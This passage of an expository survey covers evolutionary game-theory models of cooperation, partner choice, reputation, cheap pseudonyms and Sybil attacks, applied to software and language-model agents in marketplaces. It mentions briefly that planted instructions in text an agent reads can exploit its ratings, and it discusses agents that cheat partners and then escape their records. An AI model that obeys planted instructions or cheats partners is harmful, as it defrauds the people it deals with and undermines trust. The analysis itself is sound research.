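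These ratios cannot be converted directly into minutes or days, because a single linking step can renew many links and a strategy update often leaves the strategy unchanged. Even so, the earlier ratio of 1,440, for an agent with a new partner every minute and a new prompt every day, is far above the changeover. If those rates stay the same, the agent's links would settle long before its strategy changed.

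### Other games and repeated deals

The same rescaling works for games with any number of strategies and for a wide class of copying rules. In a zero-sum game of rock-paper-scissors, fast linking cannot alter whether the three strategies coexist stably. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can make tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) stable if agents with the same strategy meet often enough.

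Traulsen and colleagues list the ways a game with two strategies can change. A game in which one strategy always has the higher payoff can become a coordination game or a game in which the two strategies coexist. Either of those can also become a game with one dominant strategy.

Pacheco and colleagues give an example with the snowdrift game, in which two agents both benefit if at least one of them does a job, and share the cost if both do it. Two software agents that need the same data cleaned would face this game. With a benefit b = 1 and a cost c = 0.8, defectors take over a population of 100 in which everyone is linked to everyone. With the linking rates of the earlier example, cooperating always gives the higher payoff, and a single cooperator can take over the population.

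In the simulated game of Traulsen and colleagues, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 3 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 5. This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 3 on every payoff. Such a constant makes no difference in an ordinary well-mixed population, but it does under active linking because some agents have more links than others. With the linking rates they used, the extra 3 lowers the tipping point from 50 to 36 per cent.

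Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, gave each agent a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 instead of making it either a cooperator or a defector. When the network adjusts quickly, the strength of a link equals the average of the two agents' levels. Agents move towards the levels of their neighbours, and more strongly towards those of neighbours that earn more.

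Without random changes in behaviour, everyone ends up cooperating at the same level, and that level is higher when the network adjusts than when everyone is linked equally to everyone else. In the simulations, the difference was negligible when b was small and became large at about b = 3c. Russell and colleagues found that, with random changes, the population could settle into a stable spread of behaviour with substantial cooperation.

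In the models so far, cooperators help every partner for as long as the link lasts. In the 2008 model of Pacheco, Traulsen and colleagues, partners play many rounds per link. Reciprocators cooperate with any new partner in the first round, but if the partner defects, they stop cooperating for the rest of the link. A defector can therefore exploit a reciprocator only once per link.

This reverses one of the earlier results. A reciprocator does better if its link with a defector lasts, since neither gains or loses anything after the first round. If the link breaks, the same defector can come back and exploit the reciprocator in a new first round. In the example, this would happen about once every 7.5 units of time, or about once every 1.3 units if links formed 100 times faster.

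Reciprocators can withstand this if links last for many rounds. If a round takes 0.1 units of time in the example, b/c has to exceed only 1.02 for a population of reciprocators to keep defectors out, or 1.08 if links form 100 times faster. When links form almost instantly, the required b/c depends mainly on how many rounds a defector stays. By the model's formula, b/c must exceed 2 if a defector leaves after two rounds on average, although the derivation assumes that links last much longer than a round.

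These reciprocators also forget past partners, so they treat a returning defector as a stranger, as would a software agent that kept no memory between sessions. An agent with a record of past partners could refuse the defector, unless the defector returned under a new identity.

### What the well-mixed description assumes

Active linking justifies treating agents that switch partners quickly as a well-mixed population only if the payoffs are also changed. With the original payoffs, the worked example would end in defection, but with the changed payoffs cooperators win if they start as half the population. Pacheco and colleagues call the equivalence "only mathematical" in the 2008 paper. The agents do not meet at random. When half the population cooperates, cooperators make up 78 per cent of a cooperator's partners in the example and 34 per cent of a defector's.

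The model avoids one difficulty of the network models because agents can copy anyone in the population, not only their partners. It could therefore apply to the translation buyer from the earlier sections if the buyer gets its behaviour from its operator's prompt, provided that operators tend to adopt whatever earns the most.

The active linking model depends on partners' behaviour affecting how long links last, and it does not explain how agents find out who is cooperating. According to *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022), active linking assumes that agents do not prefer to befriend cooperators over defectors, which contradicts empirical results. An agent's own strategy determines how eagerly it links to anyone, and agents select partners by their behaviour only when links break.

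All agents of one type also share the same linking habits, which never change. Van Segbroeck, Lenaerts and colleagues (2010), reviewing work on active linking, report that cooperation increases when there are more ways of responding to bad partners. Cooperation may be harder to sustain when linking habits change over time. In the simulations of *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, cooperation spread quickly while agents rarely linked at random. Random linking then became more common, because almost any new partner was worth having in a cooperative population. Once random linking was common enough, defectors took over again.

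The same could happen with software agents. If nearly all sellers in a marketplace are honest, buyers save time and money by checking less and connecting to whichever seller answers first. In active linking terms, links form faster and bad ones last longer, and both changes lower r.

Any two agents in the population must also be able to link. Traulsen and colleagues found that if agents instead look for new partners among their current partners' neighbours, the problem no longer reduces to a simple change of payoffs and has to be simulated.

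The most important assumption for software is probably that agents copy those with the highest total earnings. This favors cooperators in the model because they have more partners. In the example with 50 cooperators, a cooperator has about 38 partners at a time and earns 0.28 from each, while a defector has about 25 and earns 0.34 from each. If operators compared agents by profit per deal instead, defection would look better in this example whatever the share of cooperators.

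An agent that deals with one partner at a time cannot make up for worse deals by having more partners. To do as well as defectors, a cooperator has to spend a larger share of its time with other cooperators than defectors do, and lose little time between partners.

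## Theory: leaving a partner when nobody keeps records

Suppose that agents deal with one partner at a time, and that those without a partner wait in a matching pool, where pairs form at random. Nobody knows what a stranger did before, so an agent learns what a new partner is like only by dealing with it. Either partner can leave after any round. An open marketplace without ratings, where any program can offer a service, would work roughly like this.

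### Stay with cooperators, leave defectors

In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) asked whether the freedom to leave can sustain cooperation by itself. Each agent in their model has a fixed strategy that determines whether it always cooperates or always defects, whether it stays with a partner that has cooperated, and whether it stays with one that has defected. This makes eight possible strategies. After each round, some agents die and newcomers replace them. Most newcomers copy the strategies that earned most in that round, and a few pick a strategy at random.

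The most important strategy is to cooperate, stay with partners that cooperate and leave those that defect. In this kind of leaving, called conditional dissociation, an agent can drop a partner because of its behaviour but cannot choose the next one.

Two agents that follow this strategy stay together until one of them dies. A defector loses such a partner after one round and returns to the pool, so defectors pile up there. Izquierdo and colleagues compare this to Gresham's law, by which worn banknotes circulate while people keep the good ones. An agent that returns to the pool is therefore more likely to meet a defector than if its partner were drawn from the whole population.

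The simulations had 400 agents playing a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and 1 added to every payoff. When agents lived for fewer than 8 rounds on average, cooperation almost vanished. When they lived for 50 rounds, substantial cooperation emerged from every starting population, even one of only defectors. With lifetimes of 20 rounds, the population could settle into substantial cooperation or almost none, and sometimes moved between the two.

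An agent keeps its strategy for life, so its lifetime in rounds measures how slowly strategies change. A defector gets a new partner nearly every round, so its lifetime in rounds is also roughly its time-scale ratio. So in this model, cooperation needs strategies to change several times more slowly than defectors change partners.

Cooperation fell before it rose. In a population of naive cooperators, which never left a partner, defectors stayed with their victims and exploited them round after round. Once the naive cooperators had died out, defectors could not exploit anyone for long, and cooperators that left defectors took over.

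Newcomers that choose their strategies at random helped populations escape from defection. In Izquierdo and colleagues' equations for large populations, cooperation wins from any starting point if lifetimes reach 38 rounds when 5 per cent of newcomers choose at random, or 182 rounds when only 1 per cent do. Operators that often rewrite their agents' prompts could therefore help cooperation to start here, although on a network they would disturb clusters. They would also reduce the cooperation that a population sustains. With lifetimes of 20 rounds and 5 per cent random newcomers, 68 per cent of pairs in the cooperative state consisted of two cooperators, compared with a predicted 86 per cent if random newcomers were very rare.

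A drawback of the freedom to leave, as *Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* points out, is that it limits how far agents can punish a partner by defecting in return, because the partner can leave.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are only an illustration and do not come from a published study. Let b = 3 and c = 1. Two cooperators stay together for L = 10 rounds on average, and every other pair splits up after one round. Cooperators make up a share x of the pool, and finding a new partner takes s rounds, during which an agent earns nothing. A cooperator's average earnings per round are

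[x(b − c)L − (1 − x)c] / [xL + 1 − x + s]

and a defector's are

xb / (1 + s)

The cooperator's formula divides what it earns from an average partner by the time this takes, including the search. A defector collects b whenever it meets a cooperator, but then has to search again.

| Cooperators in the pool | Cooperator, no delay | Defector, no delay | Cooperator, delay of 1 round | Defector, delay of 1 round |
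|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.97 | 2.70 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Without a delay, defectors earn more than cooperators when everyone in the pool cooperates but less when only half do, so the two types coexist. They earn the same, about 1.82 per round, when 61 per cent of the pool are cooperators. Defectors then make up 39 per cent of the pool but only 9 per cent of the population, because most cooperators are outside the pool in lasting pairs. If cooperators start as less than about 6 per cent of the pool, they rarely find one another and die out.

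This mix gives everyone 91 per cent of the payoff of 2 per round that full cooperation would bring. A well-mixed population without the option to leave would end up earning nothing.

If finding a partner takes no time, defectors never disappear from the pool of agents looking for one. A defector earns xb per round, where x is the share of cooperators in the pool, and a cooperator earns at most b − c. The two therefore earn the same only if defectors make up at least c/b of the pool, which is one third here. If cooperating pairs lasted 100 rounds, defectors would still be 34 per cent of the pool but less than 1 per cent of the population.

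How long must cooperating pairs last? For the donation game, the condition that Izquierdo and colleagues derived simplifies to

L ≥ [(b + c) / (b − c)]²

The threshold for L is 4 rounds if b = 3c, 9 rounds if b = 2c and 25 rounds if b = 1.5c. A buyer that switches sellers after every purchase to save a little money has an L of 1, which is too short however large b is.

Mistakes also shorten partnerships. Suppose two cooperating agents each have a failed call in 5 per cent of rounds, and a failed call looks like defection. If both agents leave after any apparent defection, even an otherwise permanent partnership would last only about 10 rounds on average.

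### What a fresh start must cost

The delay in the example changes the outcome because defectors search far more often than cooperators. With a delay of one round, cooperators do better at any share of the pool above about 6 per cent, and they can eliminate defectors completely. A fully cooperative population can resist defectors only if

s > cL / [(b − c)L − b]

which is about 0.59 rounds in the example.

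Izquierdo and colleagues found the same effect when agents in the pool had only a 50 per cent chance of finding a partner in each round, which means an average wait of one round. This wait reduced the lifetime needed for cooperation and raised the share of cooperating pairs among agents with a partner.

The delay needed to eliminate defectors is measured in rounds, so it would be about 35 seconds if a deal takes a minute and about 14 hours if a deal takes a day. A software agent that could find a new partner within a second would face almost no delay in either case, so some defectors would survive. A marketplace could impose a waiting time, but honest agents whose partners had left would have to wait too.

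There is a more general way to see what protects cooperation. Suppose everyone cooperates and each new partnership costs an agent F in lost earnings. A cooperator bears this cost once every L rounds and earns b − c − F/L per round. An agent that cheats every partner bears it every round and earns b − F. Cheating doesn't pay if

F > cL / (L − 1)

In the example F must exceed 1.11, slightly more than the 1 that an agent saves by defecting once. The delay of 0.59 rounds has the same effect, because agents lose 1.89 per round while they wait, or about 1.11 in total.

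An agent can be worse off after starting over even without waiting. In the mix of cooperators and defectors, an agent that gives up a good partner may well meet a defector next.

### Trust-building and small first deals

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies a very large population in which agents find new partners immediately and can use any strategy. It proves that everyone cooperating with strangers in the first round can't be an equilibrium, because an agent that defected and left every time would earn the highest possible payoff.

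In some other models, victims can punish a cheat by defecting against everyone they meet until the defection reaches the cheat. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that this threat of contagion fails in their model because the population is infinitely large.

Their alternative is a trust-building period. Both partners defect for the first T rounds and cooperate after that, and either leaves if the other departs from this pattern. A cheat therefore has to repeat the unproductive opening rounds with every new partner.

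In the example, one such round is enough if each cooperating pair has a 10 per cent chance of ending after any round. Everyone then earns 1.8 per round, while an agent that always cheated in the second round would earn about 1.4. If b were 2 instead of 3, two rounds would be needed.

A trust-building period lasts a fixed number of rounds, so unlike a search delay, it remains just as effective when agents find new partners faster. Two agents that recognise each other as well-meaning might agree to skip the opening rounds. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara suggest that such talk would shorten the period to the minimum that deters cheating, but no further, if agents that agree on a shorter period must themselves be able to resist cheats.

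Starting with a small deal wastes less than starting with an unproductive round. In the example, partners could start with a deal of up to 44 per cent of the normal size and cooperate fully afterwards. Everyone would earn 1.89 per round. Without records or delays, that is the most they can earn if they all follow the same rule, since anyone who expected more from starting again with a new partner would gain by cheating an established one.

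Ghosh and Ray (1996) found in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* that relationships between strangers start with a testing phase and move on to cooperation if the test succeeds. In their model, some players are short-sighted and the others are patient enough to cooperate, and the test separates the two groups. In Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model, by contrast, all players can be identical, and the opening rounds only lower their payoffs.

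Ghosh and Ray concluded that the short-sighted players make cooperation possible because their presence makes it less attractive to start a new relationship. They also found that adding more patient players affects cooperation very differently from making the already patient players more patient. This makes sense because replacing short-sighted players with patient ones also makes it easier for a cheat to start again with a new partner.

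A mix of strategies can also help when all players are identical. In one numerical example of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, two cooperators earn 55 each, and a defector earns 60 against a cooperator, who loses 1. If everyone goes through one trust-building round, they earn about 50 per round. There is also a stable mix in which nearly nine in ten agents in the pool cooperate immediately and the rest defect in the first round. Everyone then earns about 54, because most pairs skip the unproductive round and the risk of meeting a first-round defector keeps agents loyal to good partners.

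Such a mix requires a fairly small temptation to defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents that defect in the first round always earn more than those that cooperate immediately, so the immediate cooperators disappear. The mix of cooperators and defectors in the worked example has the same problem. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge that trust-builders can invade it, because they exploit cooperators as defectors do but cooperate with one another after the first round. With these numbers, trust-builders would also displace the immediate cooperators, and everyone would earn 1.8 per round instead of 1.82.

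Izquierdo and colleagues proved that no finite mix of strategies is completely safe from invasion if agents live long enough, because strategies that do just as well as the existing ones can always spread by chance and open the way for an invader. For example, suppose all agents defect and never leave. An agent that defects until its partner cooperates, and then cooperates forever, behaves just like the others and may become common by luck. Another agent can then exploit it by cooperating once and defecting from the next round on.

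A similar drift could affect software. In a marketplace where everyone cooperates, an agent would do as well as before if its prompt lost the rule to leave defectors, and its operator would notice the omission only when a defector arrived.

Both trust-building and delays rely on time being valuable. In these models an agent has one partner at a time, so an unproductive round is a lost opportunity. But an operator that can run extra copies of its agent for almost nothing could go through the opening rounds with thousands of partners at once and then cheat them all. To deter such an operator, each new partnership would need a direct price, such as the dues for newcomers that some theories of reputation propose.

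Some information about the past can also shorten the trust-building period. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012) showed that this happens if former partners can issue a letter confirming that the partnership reached the cooperative stage. Partners are willing to provide such letters even if doing so somewhat lowers their own payoff.

### Leaving the game altogether

An agent might also stop dealing with others and accept a modest but safe payoff. For example, a company's agent could do a translation itself, slowly, instead of buying one. On its own, this exit option does not help cooperation in a well-mixed population.

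Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, gave agents three choices: cooperate, defect or exit. They used a mild prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns between 1 and 2 from a cooperator, and the other payoffs from playing are zero. If partners meet only once, everyone ends up exiting, even when the payoff for exiting is tiny, because a small certain gain is better than the risk of meeting a defector.

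The result changes if the same partners play enough rounds or if agents have reputations. Exiting is then better than mutual defection, so a population of defectors can't last. Once the defectors have gone, cooperating is better than exiting. Shen and colleagues conclude that exit supports cooperation in a well-mixed population only when combined with another mechanism that makes cooperation possible.

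This seems to contradict Izquierdo and colleagues, who found that leaving is enough for cooperation to arise, but their model already includes repetition, because agents play many rounds with a partner that cooperates and leave only when it defects. They note that cooperation cannot arise in the model if agents never leave, or if they leave whatever their partner does.

Exit also has less clear-cut effects when agents have fixed neighbours. When Shen and colleagues placed agents on a grid, a positive but modest exit payoff usually produced a cycle in which defectors displaced cooperators, exiters displaced defectors, and cooperators displaced exiters. Cooperators took over the grid only in a small range of conditions, and everyone exited when the exit payoff was above about 0.52.

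In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players permanently leave a repeated game. Two cooperators earn 3 each per round, and two defectors earn 1 each. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. If either partner leaves, both live alone and earn a fixed payoff z per round for the rest of their lives.

If z is above 3, everyone lives alone. If it is below 1, leaving is no better than mutual defection, so the option to leave makes little difference. Between these values, cooperators that leave defectors can do well if agents are likely to survive from one round to the next. With a 90 per cent chance of survival and z = 2.5, these cooperators take over from defectors. With a 75 per cent chance, the formula gives a stable mix of about 88 per cent such cooperators and 12 per cent defectors.

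A higher z makes it easier to leave a defector, but it also reduces what the defector loses when its partner leaves. The threat of losing a partner therefore does little to deter a software agent that can earn nearly as much elsewhere.

Agents may also step out for just a few rounds. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) simulated groups of three whose members repeatedly chose to contribute to a common fund, contribute nothing, or sit out for a small fixed payoff. Cooperation reached 93.9 per cent, but it was low when members could not sit out, and when they could sit out but played only once.

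The strategies responsible for this answered a defection with one round of defecting and one of sitting out, in either order, and then returned to cooperation. When Chen and colleagues removed these strategies, which were fewer than 1 per cent of those available, cooperation fell to 71.5 per cent. Removing their closest variants as well reduced it to 40.2 per cent. Partners in these groups stay the same throughout a game, so the result applies to temporarily refusing to play, not to looking for a new partner.

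### Defectors that keep moving

Even without public records, agents can remember their past partners. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early simulation study by Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, simulated 30 players who kept a running estimate of what they could expect to earn from each of the others. In each round, a player offered a game to the most promising partner and refused offers from anyone whose estimate was below a minimum. Successful players then passed on their strategies, with some random changes.

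Most populations evolved almost full cooperation. In others, players defected a few times at the start and then cooperated, much like trust-builders. But when players tolerated very little defection, or when refusal and isolation carried little penalty, some populations ended with nobody making or accepting offers. Ashlock and colleagues call these players wallflowers. Software agents that can refuse partners without penalty might end up isolated too if they give up on partners too easily, especially if they treat every technical failure as defection.

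The players in these simulations had to discover good strategies but were given the choice-and-refusal rule. Simulations of learning can test whether agents discover for themselves that they should leave defectors.

Ashlock and colleagues also warn that defectors risk isolation in small populations but may escape punishment in large ones by moving from partner to partner. Their simulations could show only the isolation, because they had 30 players and a defector ran out of new partners after 29. In a marketplace of 10,000 agents, a defector could cheat a new partner every minute for almost a week before meeting one that remembered it. Its victims could stop it sooner only by warning other agents.

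## Theory: choosing partners by their record when identities are cheap

If a marketplace publishes every agent's past behavior, buyers can turn a cheat away before losing anything to it. A cheat then gains little by moving from partner to partner, unless it can also escape its record by taking a new identity.

### Competing to be chosen

When individuals can compare partners before they commit, those who want a partner have to offer more. Noë and Hammerstein (1994) illustrate this in *Biological Markets* with an invented snake and bird. The snake nests in the open desert, and its eggs survive better if a bird shades them with its tail. On average, 2 eggs survive without a bird, 4 with a short-tailed bird and 6 with a long-tailed one. The bird's eggs survive only if the snake guards them. A place on the nest is worth 6 eggs to the bird, but growing a short tail reduces its reproduction by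 the equivalent of 1 egg and a long tail by 3, even if it finds no place.

A lone bird can grow a short tail, because the snake still does better with it than with no bird. If two birds want the same place, the snake takes the one with the longer tail and picks at random between equals. Each bird can then expect the following:

| | Other bird has a short tail | Other bird has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
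| Short tail | 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 3 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Both birds grow long tails, so each expects a payoff of 0 instead of 2, while 6 of the snake's eggs survive instead of 4. The snake benefits because the birds fail to cooperate. If they could agree to keep their tails short, both would gain at the snake's expense.

Noë and Hammerstein found the same effect in markets with many traders if comparing offers is easy. Once the ratio of suppliers to choosers passes a critical value, which would be about 1.7 with the birds' numbers, only high effort by suppliers is stable. If choosers meet suppliers one at a time and lose a lot with each further search, it can also be stable over a very wide range of ratios for suppliers to make little effort and choosers to accept anything.

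A buyer's software agent can ask fifty translation sellers for a quote in the time a person needs to ask one. But the model leaves out cheating, so it suits offers that a partner can inspect at once, such as the insect that a male scorpionfly brings to a female. Females refuse small insects when many males have something to offer and accept any insect when few do. A buyer that cannot read the target language sees a translation's price immediately but may never learn its quality. Easy search then makes sellers compete on price, and favours honest sellers only if buyers can see how earlier jobs turned out. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, stress that trade without binding contracts needs terms that prevent cheating even when every trader acts in its own interest.

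The choosers' standards can also evolve. *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008) simulates individuals that each have a fixed level of cooperativeness and a fixed minimum that they accept from a partner. After each round, partners stay together or separate and meet new partners at random. Separation lowers an individual's payoff, so those whose partners keep leaving do worse. According to Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation*, cooperativeness and choosiness rose together when individuals lived for many rounds. Individuals benefit more from being cooperative when partners are choosy, and they benefit more from being choosy when cooperative partners are available.

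Being choosy about partners helps only while they differ. Noë and Hammerstein therefore built some variation into their model by letting low effort occasionally produce a good offer. If most sellers in a marketplace run the same model with similar prompts, buyers might have little reason to compare them.

In McNamara and colleagues' model, individuals leave partners that are not generous enough, as well as those that defect. Like agents that leave only after a defection, they still risk being exploited in the first round.

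### How many partners must know the record

A record can prevent this first loss. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when individuals help those who have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund modelled it in 1998 with an "image score" that rises when an individual helps and falls when it refuses. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) gives Nowak and Sigmund's condition that indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the chance q of knowing a recipient's record exceeds c/b.

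Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to be defectors. A cooperator earns b − c per round. A defector saves c but receives b only from the fraction 1 − q of partners that do not know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. The cooperator does better if q is greater than c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. Assortment in a well-mixed population must exceed the same value, because records work by directing help towards cooperators.

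This calculation gives a defector one attempt per round. If a partner refuses it, it earns nothing until the next round, whereas a software agent could ask another partner within a second. The following extension is only an illustration and does not come from a published study. Let a refusal take a fraction s of the time that a deal takes, and suppose that agents otherwise find partners immediately. A defector meets q/(1 − q) refusals on average before each deal, so it earns b / [1 + sq/(1 − q)] per round. Cooperators do better if

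q > c / [c + s(b − c)]

If a refusal takes as long as a deal, the threshold for q is c/b again. If a deal takes a minute and a refusal takes a second, q has to exceed 97 per cent instead of 33. So when search is fast, a record that only some partners see is almost useless. A public registry that every agent consults before dealing could still raise q that high, since a lookup is as fast as a refusal.

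### Defectors that drop their records

A defector that takes a new identity after every deal has no record, so its q is zero no matter how good the registry is. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call such agents whitewashers.

They first set whitewashers against tit-for-tat. If identities are free, a whitewasher collects b from a tit-for-tat player in every round, which is the highest possible payoff. Whitewashers still do better if tit-for-tat players help strangers only some of the time. Tit-for-tat can resist them if a new identity costs more than c/w, where w is the probability of another round. With c = 1 and w = 0.9 this is 1.11, which is also what a new partnership had to cost in the earlier example, where cooperating pairs lasted 10 rounds. If an identity costs more than b, even an agent that always defects does better to keep its old one.

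Feldman and Chuang then added whitewashers to the image-score model. The other agents, called discriminators, help anyone with a good score and refuse anyone with a bad one. They help strangers with probability p. If half the agents start with a good score, discriminators can win only if p is below one half, but they can win at higher values of p if all agents start with a good score.

Distrust of strangers still lowers payoffs after the whitewashers have gone. An agent that refuses a stranger gets a bad score, so others then refuse it too. The average payoff ends up proportional to p, so a population that helps strangers less than half of the time earns less than half of what it would with full trust.

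Whitewashers also gain when strategies change slowly. In the long run, only a share p of discriminators have a good score, because every refusal counts against the agent that refuses. Discriminators then receive help exactly as often as strangers do, but they also pay to help others. Any early lead over whitewashers fades. With b = 3, c = 1, 90 per cent discriminators and every score public, Feldman and Chuang's formula gives these limits:

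| Average rounds before strategies change | Discriminators win if p is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,440 | 1% |

The last row fits an agent that makes a deal every minute and gets a new prompt every day. When agents had no records and could only leave bad partners, changing strategy this slowly helped cooperators.

### Dues for newcomers

Part of this difficulty arises because a crude score treats a justified refusal like any other defection. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick assumed that every identity has a complete public history, which lets players tell justified refusals from other defections. In their model, players meet at random each round and play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. After each round, a share α of players leave and newcomers replace them.

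When identities are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those that misbehaved in the previous round. This rule fails when identities are free, because players that misbehave can return as newcomers. Threatening that everyone will defect forever after any defection would also fail in a large population. Someone will defect by mistake in almost every round, and a single mistake would end all cooperation.

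A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" survives such mistakes. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Within each group, players cooperate with one another. A player that cheats and then changes its identity becomes a newcomer again, so established players will sometimes defect against it.

Established players can deter cheating without defecting against every newcomer. Cheating once gains a player 1, but a newcomer loses 2 when it cooperates with a partner that defects, because it earns −1 instead of 1. If players stay for 10 rounds on average, established players need to defect in only about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers.

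With very few mistakes in a large population, players on average earn

1 − α / (2 − α)

of what full cooperation would bring. They lose about 5 per cent if they stay for 10 rounds and about half a per cent if they stay for 100. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can do significantly better. Hu and colleagues summarise the result by writing that cooperation collapses when identities are free, but this overstates it. Each player loses only about half of the payoff from one cooperative deal over its whole life.

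The proof rests on two observations: established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a fresh start unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create this gap is for established players to take from newcomers. A defector and a cooperator together earn 1, while two defectors earn 0. Schemes in which newcomers build trust through small deals waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

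Something like dues exists in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and game card collectors who expected newcomers to send their cards first.

For agents that switch partners quickly, dues have an important advantage over the trust-building periods that partners without records need. An agent pays dues once per identity, instead of having to build trust with each new partner. It can then change partners every round and keep its good record.

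### The price of a new identity

Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone knows about a defection by the next round. Real records take time to spread, and a defector can use the delay. The calculation here is again only an illustration. Suppose that a defector can exploit K partners before its record reaches the others, and that a new identity costs e. A cooperator would earn K(b − c) from these K deals. The defector earns Kb and then pays e to start again, so cheating does not pay if

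e ≥ Kc

If reports take an hour to appear and an agent makes one deal a minute, K is 60. If its operator runs 100 copies under the same identity, K is 6,000. To deter a seller that saves 10 cents on each bad translation it delivers, a new identity would have to cost at least $6 in the first case and $600 in the second.

Honest agents have to pay for an identity too. With b = 3 and c = 1, they recover the price after K/2 deals, which is 30 deals if K is 60 and 3,000 if K is 6,000. A price high enough to deter a large operator could therefore keep small sellers out. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which some players are rich and care only a hundredth as much about money as the others. A fee that deters the rich players would have to exceed 100, but the others can expect to earn only about 10 in their lifetimes. Publishing reports faster avoids this problem because it lowers K, and so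 lowers the price everyone has to pay.

### Many identities at once

An operator can also use many identities at once, for instance to praise its own agents. Douceur described this Sybil attack in 2002 and, according to Hu and colleagues, showed that it is always possible unless a central authority limits how many identities each party can have.

A better formula for calculating scores cannot fully solve the problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no reputation function can be symmetric, non-trivial and proof against Sybil identities. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if the scores stay the same when agents swap names. Such a function depends only on the pattern of ratings, and an attacker can copy that whole pattern with fake identities. The copy of the best-rated agent then has the same score as the original, although no honest agent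 has ever dealt with it.

The result does not rule out asymmetric functions, which treat some agents differently from others. For example, a buyer might count only ratings that connect to sellers it already trusts. Two buyers may then see different scores for the same seller, and a newcomer that nobody trusts has no score that counts. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric mechanisms resist Sybil identities, and propose stricter requirements.

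### Whether a language-model agent can have a reputation

Hu and colleagues think that the difficulty goes deeper than cheap identities. A reputation system presupposes that the same agent stays behind a name, that its past predicts its future, and that losing its good name changes what it does. They argue that language-model agents lack all of these properties:

| Feature of the agent | Effect on its record |
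|---|---|
| It consists of a model, a prompt, tools and a memory | Its operator can replace any part while the name and rating stay the same |
| Its character depends on text and can drift during use | Good behaviour in the past may not predict the next deal |
| Its memory is separate from the model, which does not change with use | A bad rating teaches it nothing lasting |
| It costs almost nothing to copy | A punished agent can return at once, and a rival can imitate a trusted one |

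An operator could also collect good ratings through thousands of small honest deals within hours and then cheat on a large one. Outsiders can exploit a trusted agent's ratings by planting instructions in text the agent reads. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation gives buyers false confidence, and that marketplaces should constrain and monitor agents while they act instead of rating them afterwards.

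Hu and colleagues accept that when a service has an identifiable operator, the operator can bear the consequences. They expect this to fail as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may have little control over what happened, and some agents may have no owner.

But the evolutionary models require only that somebody, or some process that selects agents, responds to earnings. The agent does not have to feel punishment. A seller with a bad record loses customers and earns less, and operators stop running agents that earn less. Even an agent without an owner needs income to pay for its computing.

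Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. They reply that the people behind each company can lose their money, jobs or freedom. Most operators of software agents today can lose these things too, so the reply supports holding operators responsible more than it supports giving up on reputation.

An operator's ability to replace an agent's parts in secret is a stronger objection, but how much it matters depends on what a record is for. If buyers use it to predict quality, a new model under an old name makes the prediction unreliable. Friedman and Resnick instead treat reputation as a motive for good behaviour. Their players can change their behaviour in any round, just as an operator can change a prompt, and they cooperate because they gain more from keeping a good record than from cheating once. This reasoning still holds after a change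 of model if the same party controls the name and would lose by misusing it. It fails if the name is easy to sell, or if someone can build a rating through many small deals and then use it to commit a very large fraud.

Hu and colleagues reply to two further objections about progress in AI. Even if each model configuration becomes more stable, its operator can still replace it. If agents learn continually from experience, sanctions might have a lasting effect on them, but the agents' behaviour would also change more often.

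They concede that large deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they see this as replacing reputation with economic regulation. They also accept that reputation can work in simulated groups of agents when identities and configurations stay fixed and nobody manipulates the ratings.

### Tying identities to owners

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to make identities last without making them public. An intermediary gives each person only one certificate for each marketplace. Cryptography lets the intermediary sign a name without seeing it, much as signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper copies the signature onto the page inside. Players distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest players want one, and a cheat cannot get a second. In their model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes.

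For software agents, the certificate would belong to the owner, whose record would then cover all of its agents. The issuer must be able to tell owners apart, which is the role of the central authority in Douceur's argument. If companies can hold certificates, a cheater could also found a new company, and e becomes the cost of founding it.

Other proposals use law or registration to tie an agent to its owner. Hu and colleagues discuss identifiers that would record who deployed an agent and its past incidents, but they object that such an identifier stays the same when the agent's configuration changes. They are more favourable to the "algorithmic corporation" of Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run, and that could hold property and be sued.

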